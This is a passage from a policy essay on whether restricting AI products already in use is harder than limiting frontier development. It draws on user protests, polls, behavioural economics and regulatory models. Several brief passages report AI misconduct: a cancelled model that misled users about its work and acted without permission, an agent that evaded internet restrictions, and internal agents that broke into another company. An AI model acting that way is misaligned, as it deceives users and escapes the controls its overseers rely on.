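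With only 19 changes, the study can't reliably separate these influences. Do and colleagues listed a change only if there was evidence that people disliked it or if users had lost access altogether, so the averages describe controversial changes, not routine updates. There is some experimental support for giving notice. In a study by Gahui Kim and others that Do and colleagues cite, people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive conversation with an AI ended.

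OpenAI promises ordinary users little more than notice when it withdraws a model. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, it promised to "always be clear about what's changing and when", but it set no minimum notice period. Large organisations get more time to adapt. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, business and university customers can switch some older models back on for a limited period. These customers may have more work to do when changing models, but they also have more bargaining power than someone with a 20-dollar subscription.

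OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after removing GPT-4o, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It announced GPT-5.6's retirement at least three weeks ahead, but some users still protested.

People may also find it harder to accept a loss if they think it could be temporary. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of communities of AI companion users, found that users who thought a company might reverse a change spent a long time trying to fix it. Clear endings that users had chosen themselves were easier to accept. OpenAI restored GPT-4o quickly in August, which may have encouraged people to expect that it would do so again.

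### Why the second protest failed

Posting under #keep4o peaked around the retirement in February, according to Wu. The failed protest was therefore larger, at least on X, than the successful one six months earlier, so the number of complaints can't explain the different results.

A better explanation is that OpenAI had less to lose by refusing in February than in August, even though the people who still wanted GPT-4o were at least as determined. In August it had removed the model, then its default, without warning, and it could calm its paying customers by restoring it. By February most of those customers had moved to newer models, some of which OpenAI had adjusted in response to the complaints. The lawsuits had probably also made GPT-4o riskier to keep.

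A small group can thus change a company's decision within days if its members care intensely and the company can easily satisfy them. The same cases suggest that most users accept a replacement, or at least don't resist it for long. We don't know how many accepted it gladly and how many stayed with it only because it was the default.

### Company decisions and laws

Naito argues that emotional attachment could make later safety rules politically difficult. That is plausible, but he studied posts about a company's product decision and didn't measure support for regulation.

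Resistance to a government ban could be stronger than these cases suggest. OpenAI wanted to retire GPT-4o, so users who objected had to organise without the company's help. If a developer fought a government ban, users who opposed it would have that help.

But users would have less power over a law than over a company. Subscribers can threaten to cancel, and a company can reverse its decision over a weekend. A legislature has to pass an amendment, and it also answers to people who never used the product, including parents who may want stricter limits. Even 400,000 users spread across the world would be a small group in any one country's elections.

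Of these AI withdrawals, only Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 followed directly from a government order. Customers had no transition period, but the model had been on sale for only three days, so they had hardly had time to build work or relationships around it. A similar order against a model that people had used for a year would be a much better test of how users react when a government takes an AI product away.

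## Is limiting frontier AI development easier than restricting AI products in use?

If a government stopped companies from training more capable AI systems, people could keep using the chatbots they already have, so they should resist this less than a withdrawal. But the companies that train these systems could lose more from such a limit than from losing a current product, and their investors and governments also have a stake. Which restriction is easier may therefore depend on whose resistance matters more.

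### Why the public might accept a limit

Nobody has built a business around a model that doesn't exist, and most of the people it would help can't know what they are missing. Suppose a future system would save 2 million people 500 euros a year each. Blocking it would cost them 1 billion euros a year, but if they don't know they would have benefited, none of them will complain to a politician. Withdrawing a chatbot that saves 200,000 people 500 euros a year each would cost a tenth as much but probably cause far more complaints. There would be exceptions, such as patients who hope that AI will find a cure, since patients have campaigned just as hard for unapproved drugs.

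Limiting frontier development would also let people keep the AI products they already use. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 57 per cent of Americans called AI bad for society, yet 50 per cent said it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Someone who holds both views could support a limit on stronger systems without giving up anything they like.

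Frequent users of AI don't seem to oppose regulating it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July. Of those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 63 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate it, and 6 per cent said too much. Among people who hadn't used AI that month, 71 per cent said too little. The groups are small enough that the eight-point gap could be due to chance.

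Wider use hasn't turned the public against regulation either. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 per cent, while the share who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 per cent. But people who want more regulation may be thinking of rules for companies or for other people, and could still object to losing their own chatbot.

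Opposition to data centres shows that the public can organise to limit AI infrastructure before it is built. Companies need data centres to train new models and to run existing ones. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* cites an analysis that found opponents delayed or blocked at least 75 American projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Organised groups were active in 49 states. In the Annenberg survey, 61 per cent of adults opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49 per cent a few months earlier. Heavy AI users were about as likely to be opposed, at 60 per cent.

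Many of these opponents worry about electricity bills, noise or jobs, and might not mind if a company trained the same model elsewhere. The figures are therefore better evidence that people will fight AI construction near their homes than that they would campaign for a national limit on training.

### Who would lose from a halt?

A company's interests can differ from those of its customers. Suppose a developer earns 1 billion euros a year from its current model and has borrowed 10 billion to build a data centre for the next one, which it expects to bring in another 3 billion a year. Withdrawing the current model would cost it 1 billion a year, while a limit on the next model would cost it 3 billion a year and leave it with the debt. The company has more reason to fight the limit, even though its customers would complain more about the withdrawal.

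Others share the company's interest in growth. Employees may own shares whose value depends on the next model, and suppliers may have expanded their factories to meet demand. Platformer reports that AI construction is using most of the world's memory and storage chips, which has helped raise the price of some Apple computers by as much as 25 per cent. A limit on frontier development could therefore hurt chip makers while making laptops cheaper. But laptop buyers would probably not campaign for it, because few would connect laptop prices with a rule about training AI.

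Developers don't always oppose limits on future systems. In 2023 Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, said that OpenAI's calls for regulation covered only systems above some threshold, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use". Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* quotes her. If she was right, OpenAI was more willing at the time to accept rules for future systems than for its existing products. A threshold that no model has reached has little effect on a company, so the company may come to oppose it once its next model is about to cross it.

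By October 2026, some leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). They may be sincerely worried. A company can also prefer a limit that binds its rivals too, since pausing alone would let them overtake it. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, claims that big AI companies exaggerate the danger to hold back competitors who distribute their models freely.

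Governments face a similar problem. Suppose one country's AI industry is ten months ahead of another's. If that country alone halts development for six months, its lead shrinks to four. Its leaders may count that as a loss, even though no citizen has lost a product. If both countries halt, the lead stays at ten months, but each has to trust or verify that the other has stopped. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Donald Trump has opposed slowing down because he fears China will gain an advantage.

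### When people count on an upgrade

Users could also resist a limit on future systems if they already count on having them. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) propose that a person's reference point for judging gains and losses is what they recently expected, even if they have never had it. Someone who misses a concert they expected to attend feels a loss, while someone who never expected to go does not.

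When several outcomes seemed possible, the person compares what happens with each of them and weights each comparison by its probability. Suppose a tool is worth 6 to its user and its successor would be worth 10. The user thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of getting the successor, and losses count twice as much as gains (λ = 2). If the company cancels the successor, the user

- has lost nothing compared with keeping the present tool
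- has lost 4 compared with getting the successor, which weighs 2 × 4 = 8.

Each comparison counts for half, so the cancellation feels like a loss of 0.5 × 8 = 4. Removing the present tool from someone who expected no upgrade feels like a loss of 2 × 6 = 12. A user who had a 50 per cent expectation of the upgrade and loses both the tool and the upgrade feels a loss of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 20 = 16. (These figures cover only the feeling of loss. The full theory also counts the value of the tool itself.)

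If p is the probability of getting the successor and s is its value, cancelling the successor feels like a loss of 2p(s − 6). Losing the present tool as well adds 12, whatever the values of p and s.

| Value of successor | Chance of getting it | Loss if only the successor goes | Loss if both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 per cent | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 90 per cent | 7.2 | 19.2 |
| 18 | 50 per cent | 12 | 24 |
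| 30 | 90 per cent | 43.2 | 55.2 |

For the same user, losing both the present tool and its successor is always worse than losing only the successor, but the ratio shrinks as expectations grow, from four times as bad in the first row to less than 1.3 times as bad in the last. Cancelling a successor worth 18 that the user has an even chance of getting feels as bad as taking the present tool from someone who expected no upgrade.

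Withdrawing a tool can even be the smaller loss if users get a good substitute. If a user who expected no upgrade loses the tool but gets a replacement worth 5, the loss is only 2 × 1 = 2, half the loss from cancelling the successor in the first row. Many withdrawals of AI models are like this, because the company moves users to another model.

Most Americans don't seem to expect large improvements. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how AI compares with professionals at various tasks now and how it will compare in ten years. For creating software, 34 per cent thought AI was better than professionals now, and 37 per cent thought it would be in ten years. For translation, the figures were 47 and 45 per cent. The change was larger for diagnosing illness, from 22 to 31 per cent. People who use AI every day may expect more, but a limit on future systems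 would probably disappoint the general public less than it would disappoint investors.

### Do expectations really set the reference point?

The experimental evidence for Kőszegi and Rabin's idea is mixed. In *Expectations as Endowments*, Marzilli Ericson and Fuster (2011) gave people an item and randomly varied the chance that they would be allowed to trade it for another. People with a smaller chance of trading were more likely to want to keep it. That fits the theory, because they had more reason to expect to go home with the item. But when Colin Camerer and others repeated the experiment in 2016, they did not find a statistically significant effect.

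Heffetz and List (2014), in *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?*, tried to separate the effect of people's expectations from the effect of being assigned an item. Assignment alone could affect people's choices, but expectations did not play a large part. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the reference point*, also found little support for expectations as the reference point in an experiment with payoffs of up to a week's salary. The two most common reference points were the present state and a security level, meaning the best of the worst outcomes on offer.

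One possible explanation is that people need time to absorb an expectation. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, showed participants repeated demonstrations of the chances they faced, instead of only stating them. The results moved towards the theory's predictions in two experiments on the endowment effect, with 480 participants in total, but not in two smaller experiments on how hard people would work.

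If Heffetz is right, the timing of a limit matters. When a company cancels a model a week before launch, users may have been looking forward to it for months. A law that stops a model before training begins gives them less time to count on it. Investors, however, may have spent years planning for systems that the public has never heard of.

### What the polls asked

Polls find broad support for slowing AI down. In an AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in October 2026, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which about 80 per cent of registered voters preferred a careful approach and 20 per cent preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which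 campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology is safe.

Slowing AI down is far more popular than stopping it. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted between 16 and 18 September and described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Voters who want both a slower pace and a lead over China may approve of a limit in principle but turn against it if China seems to be catching up.

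Support for a ban also depends on the alternatives people are offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online (*AI Toplines*, 2026). The survey described a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than existing ones, until research showed that such systems would be safe, and guardrails in the form of mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models. Voters chose between two approaches at a time, with the following results in per cent.

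| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation or guardrails | 8 | 78 | 14 |
| No regulation or a ban | 17 | 63 | 19 |
| A ban or guardrails | 21 | 66 | 13 |

At least 42 per cent of voters (63 − 21) chose the ban over no regulation but didn't choose it over guardrails. Many of the 63 per cent therefore wanted some regulation but would have preferred a milder kind. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That statement was easy to agree with because it included no downsides or alternatives.

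None of these questions asked people to give up a chatbot or a feature they already used. The parents who valued AI subscriptions for their teenagers came closer to facing that choice. Without a warning about test scores, 44 per cent of them preferred that no student could use AI tools. The 63 and 44 per cent figures do not show that a ban on development is more popular, because the questions and respondents were different and the parents were deciding about something their children would lose. A fair comparison would ask the same people about both restrictions and describe the harm in the same words.

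Polls also don't measure how hard people will fight. Someone who tells an interviewer that AI is moving too fast gives up nothing by saying so, and may not care enough to base their vote on it.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model wrote better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and could handle complex jobs on its own. But in tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also continued some tasks without asking permission, even when this meant using outside tools in risky ways. OpenAI gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

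The previous week, OpenAI had halted training of its most powerful models after one of its agents got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company said the two decisions were separate. The training halt was closer to a limit on frontier development because it affected unfinished systems. But OpenAI made both decisions itself, so neither shows how it would respond to a law that forced it to stop.

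The Digital Trends article doesn't mention any protest by users, and its writer would rather wait for a more honest model. By contrast, GPT-4o's final retirement led to a petition with more than 21,000 signatures. One article doesn't prove that nobody complained about GPT-6.1 Astra, but a milder reaction would be consistent with the claim that withdrawing a technology meets more resistance than blocking a new one.

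Several other differences could also explain a milder reaction:

- OpenAI had told the public that GPT-6.1 Astra could be deceptive, while many users of GPT-4o trusted it.
- GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old, so people still had a very capable model and little time to become impatient for the next one.
- OpenAI hoped to reuse the cancelled model as a basis for later versions, so users could expect to get some of the improvements eventually.
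- Some people had treated GPT-4o as a companion, but nobody outside the company could have formed a relationship with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Only the last difference is part of what makes a withdrawal harder. A company could withdraw a deceptive product that people already use, or cancel an excellent one that people have waited a year for.

The cancellation was probably easier for OpenAI's investors to accept because OpenAI was still planning better models. It intended to focus on making future models safer and expected them to be even more capable, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*. Investors would not have that prospect under a law that limited capability for several years.

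### A government can also act quickly against a product in use

In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 for all its customers, which is evidence against the claim that products in use are always harder to restrict. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions within a month, after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks in its models. According to Platformer, heavy users celebrated the model's return, though some were then disappointed to learn that an older, less capable model would handle certain coding tasks.

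The model had been on sale for only three days before the order, so this disappointment may have come more from the news of its return than from dependence on it, which would fit the idea that expectations matter. But the quick settlement is weak evidence of users' influence, because Anthropic was negotiating with the government and both sides wanted an agreement.

### How could researchers test the difference?

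A good experiment would vary only whether people already have the product. Researchers could recruit people who have never used a particular AI tool and divide them at random into four groups:

- The first gets the tool for three months and expects to keep it.
- The second also gets it for three months, but learns at the start that access will then end.
- The third doesn't get the tool yet, but has a firm date for receiving it.
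- The fourth only reads a description of the tool.

After the three months, the researchers would tell everyone about the same real proposal to bar the tool. To measure action, which polls do not, they would then record who signs a petition against the proposal and how much of a 20-euro payment each person gives to the campaign.

Comparing the first and fourth groups would show the whole effect of having the tool. The second group would learn as much about the tool as the first, so a difference between those two would suggest that expecting to keep it matters. If the third group resisted more than the fourth, that would mean expectations matter even without use. If 40 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the fourth signed, the researchers would need about 360 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

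This would test only public resistance, not the effect of multimillion-dollar lobbying or a government's fear of falling behind a rival. To study industry resistance, researchers could compare how much the same companies spend opposing limits on future models with how much they spend opposing restrictions on products they already sell.

### Should the law restrict uses instead?

Some critics, including Ng, think the law should restrict harmful applications and leave development alone, regardless of which is easier to restrict. Ng argues that exaggerated fears of nuclear power held it back, and that millions of people died early from the air pollution caused by other energy sources. He thinks that slowing AI could similarly deprive many people of its benefits. If he is right, a limit on development could do great harm without provoking much protest, as Huber argued the licensing of new drugs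 does.

Enforcement is another reason to concentrate on uses. A fraud law can apply whether or not the criminal used AI, so a court doesn't have to decide how powerful a model may be. A limit on development requires some measure of capability and officials who can check what companies are training. Ng also worries that a badly designed law in one American state could hold back development in all 50. He supports federal rules that would override such laws while leaving states free to enforce general consumer protection.

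But some harm can occur before a company sells anything. Digital Trends reports that in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, during a cybersecurity test. A law that covers only how customers use finished products would not have prevented this. Laws against hacking might apply, but only after the damage. People who fear that a future system could escape human control therefore have reason to want limits on development, even if they agree with Ng about ordinary products.

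Restricting uses could also provoke more public resistance. Quinnipiac found that 20 per cent of Americans had used AI for medical advice, 15 per cent for personal advice and 5 per cent for companionship. A rule against any of these uses would take away something that people already value. Developers might still prefer such a rule to a limit on training, because they could keep building stronger models and selling them for other purposes.

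## Can AI products be released so that they can later be withdrawn?

A government worried about a new AI product can allow a limited release instead of blocking it, then watch for harm and withdraw the product if necessary. But by the time the harm is clear, users and businesses may fight to keep the product.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). Once a technology's harms are clear, changing it has become slow and costly. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the dilemma to generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

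Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the difficulty of restricting a technology later to groups that have formed around it and want it to continue. Policy feedback protects pensions in much the same way. Callander's *Regulating AI* (2025) describes a race between policymakers and a new interest group.

Parson also argues that the dilemma is often less severe than it sounds. Regulators can act early when a new machine causes a familiar kind of harm, as when a new engine emits a pollutant that chemists already understand. Nuclear plants are harder to analyse, but there are fairly few of them, competent organisations run them, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Parson counts AI among the difficult cases because the term covers many technologies whose effects depend on how people use them. Still, some AI risks are more familiar than others. Fraud is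 familiar to banks, for example, but nobody has yet observed how decades of companionship with a chatbot affect a person.

Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe his advice to keep several options open and prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct. For example, a hospital might pay 20,000 euros a year to keep its old booking system running alongside a new AI one. If returning to the old system would otherwise cost 300,000 euros, the payment is worthwhile if the chance of needing to return in a given year is above 1 in 15.

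### Two models of cautious release

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, such as mass unemployment or disinformation that damages democracy. If it does, each sector already using it might be unable to switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the more confident people become that there won't be one.

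In simplified notation, a sector should adopt the new technology when

g > p × a × s × L

where

- g is the extra output it would gain this year
- p is the current probability that the technology will ever cause a disaster
- a is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive, if one is coming
- s is the probability that the sector couldn't switch back
- L is the total loss if it couldn't.

Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with p at 20 per cent, a at 0.05 (an average wait of 20 years) and s at 50 per cent. If L is 1 billion euros, the sector should adopt only if it would gain more than 5 million euros a year. After 20 years without a disaster, p falls to about 8 per cent, and the threshold for the same L falls to about 2.1 million euros a year.

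Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the old technology's productivity grows by 2 per cent a year. If the new one's grows by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, adoption should take almost 60, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Firms would move faster if left alone, since they bear only part of the damage. One remedy they suggest is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

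The case for delay in this model depends entirely on the chance of being unable to switch back. If that chance is zero, every sector should adopt the technology as soon as it is more productive.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) focuses on testing, using a model with one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can test an AI product by releasing it to some or all of the population, and a larger test is more likely to reveal harm. For instance, if a test with 10,000 users would certainly be informative, one with 2,500 might have a 50 per cent chance of being informative.

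The developer expects less harm to others than the public does, and bears little of that harm. A tax could correct for this, but the regulator would need to know what the developer believes. The developer would have a reason to fake pessimism, because optimists would pay more.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule in two stages. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator approves a full release. Otherwise, it requires a test with a limited number of users, then either approves the product for everyone or orders its withdrawal. In their model, this rule achieves the best possible result for society. Financial regulators in more than 50 places already run "sandboxes", in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers.

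### What if users resist?

Neither model includes users who resist a withdrawal. Acemoglu and Lensman mention that schools may be unable to stop using ChatGPT even if it harms learning, but they treat the probability of being stuck as fixed, so it is the same for a sector that adopted the technology last week as for one that adopted it 20 years ago. If dependence grows with use, short trials are safer than their model implies, and long ones are riskier.

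Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer can reverse the first release with no later effects. Someone who loses the product is then exactly as well off as someone who never had it, which rules out both loss aversion and lost investment.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that nobody can ever scale a technology back. It recommends a cap on the technology's use that a regulator can raise as evidence comes in.

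A hypothetical example shows why these assumptions matter. Suppose a product is worth 10 to society if it is safe and −40 if it is harmful, and has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful. Releasing it to everyone has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so blocking it is better.

Now suppose the government can run a trial that reveals whether the product is harmful. The trial costs 5 if it is. If the government then fails to withdraw the product, it does a further 35 of harm. If q is the probability that withdrawal succeeds, the expected value of the trial is

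7 − 1.5 − 10.5(1 − q)

The trial is worth running only if q is above about 48 per cent. The table shows the trial's value under each model's assumption about withdrawal.

| Assumption | q | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal always works (Guerreiro and colleagues) | 1 | 5.5 |
| Withdrawal works half the time (Acemoglu and Lensman's example) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Withdrawal never works (Koh and Sanguanmoo) | 0 | −5 |

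A regulator who assumes that withdrawal always works will expect to gain 5.5. If q is really 0.3, the trial loses 1.85 on average.

Smaller trials may be easier to end but can miss the harm. Suppose the government can always end a small trial, and the trial causes a loss of only 1 if the product is harmful, but it detects the harm only 60 per cent of the time. If the government releases the product whenever the trial finds nothing, the expected value is 7 − 0.3 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 40), or about 2. The larger trial is then better only if q is above about 67 per cent.

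### Keeping withdrawal possible

Whether a product can be withdrawn depends first on how it was released. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, so q depends on whether anyone stops it. An *open-weight* model is one that people can download and run themselves. The developer can't recall those copies, so q is close to zero regardless of how users feel.

*Small trials* limit how many people depend on a product. This should reduce organised resistance to withdrawing it, but the popularity of sandboxes among regulators isn't evidence that it does. People outside a trial may also demand the product, as families did with the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen.

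Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap that lets a regulator expand a trial without having to reverse it. A regulator might let 10,000 people use a companion chatbot, then 50,000, then 250,000. If harm appears at 50,000, the regulator stops raising the cap. Existing users keep their access, and the limit affects only people who don't yet have it. But the existing users remain exposed, so a serious harm would still call for a withdrawal. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove mathematically that, under their assumptions, a regulator would have no reason to abandon the cap later, but their model doesn't include lobbying.

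A *fixed end date* is meant to change the reference point. People who know from the start that access will end after three months may not come to count on it. The experiments on expectations give this mixed support, and drug companies came to treat provisional approvals as permanent. An end date more dependably changes who has to act, because the product's defenders must win an extension, as with the expiring American health insurance subsidies.

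*Notice* and *portability* mainly reduce what each user loses. Practical help seemed to ease users' loneliness after changes to AI companions, but the effect of notice was less clear. For businesses, *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models when firms should adopt AI and includes the value of designs that let a firm change suppliers without rebuilding its work. This supports portability in theory but doesn't show that such firms would accept a withdrawal more readily.

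*Substitutes* have the best historical support, as the contrast between car drivers and pilots over leaded fuel suggests. But a close substitute may cause the same harm. If users are emotionally dependent on an AI companion, moving them to another would reduce their resistance to the withdrawal without solving the problem.

*Grandfathering* avoids resistance from existing users by letting them keep the product, as Replika did when it restored erotic role-play for them. It makes most sense when the harm depends on the total number of users, because restricting new users then still reduces it. It makes less sense when the product harms the people who keep it. Announcing a cut-off date could also cause a rush to sign up, just as the light bulb phase-out led some Germans to stockpile bulbs.

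Companies also need to prepare for withdrawal. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a framework for restricting or shutting down advanced AI models after release, and lists potential harm to the company as one disincentive to act. A developer may hesitate to pull a profitable model if its customers would move to a rival, so a plan is more credible if all the main developers have to follow it.

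### The cost of caution

Trials and caps also deny benefits to people who mostly never know what they missed, as Huber argued about licensing new products. These losses can change the result of the worked example. Suppose that, if the product is safe, running a trial first loses society 2 because everyone outside the trial has to wait. That lowers the trial's expected value by 1.4, so it is worth running only if q is above 61 per cent. If the chance of harm is only 5 per cent, immediate release is worth 7.5 and the trial at most 7.35, even if withdrawal always works. This fits Guerreiro and colleagues' rule that regulators should approve low-risk products without a test. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of open-weight releases, includes an explicit yearly loss from delay. That loss is hard to estimate, but omitting it from the calculation means assuming it is zero.

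The economist Gans (2024) further objects, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, that Acemoglu and Lensman assume people learn about harms at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. If people learn mainly from real use, waiting delays both the benefits and the discovery of harms. Gans concludes that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. He thinks misinformation and disruption to education are hard to assess in a laboratory, according to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*.

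But wide use also makes adoption hard to reverse. In a separate commentary, Gans (2024) recommends small experiments and reforms that would make AI adoption more reversible, so his position is closer to the cautious models than it first appears.

Another option is to let companies release products and make them pay for any damage. In another paper, Gans finds that such liability rules work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Guerreiro and colleagues are less hopeful about this approach, because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much and no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

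End dates can also be extended, as the first one for the larger American insurance subsidies was. Each extension gives people more time to build work and habits around a product, which may make the next deadline harder to enforce.

A government could make extensions harder to get by ending an AI trial automatically unless the company produces new evidence that the product is safe. Methyl bromide exemptions similarly lapsed unless growers made their case again. Officials would still have to be willing to turn down an AI company whose users want to keep the product.
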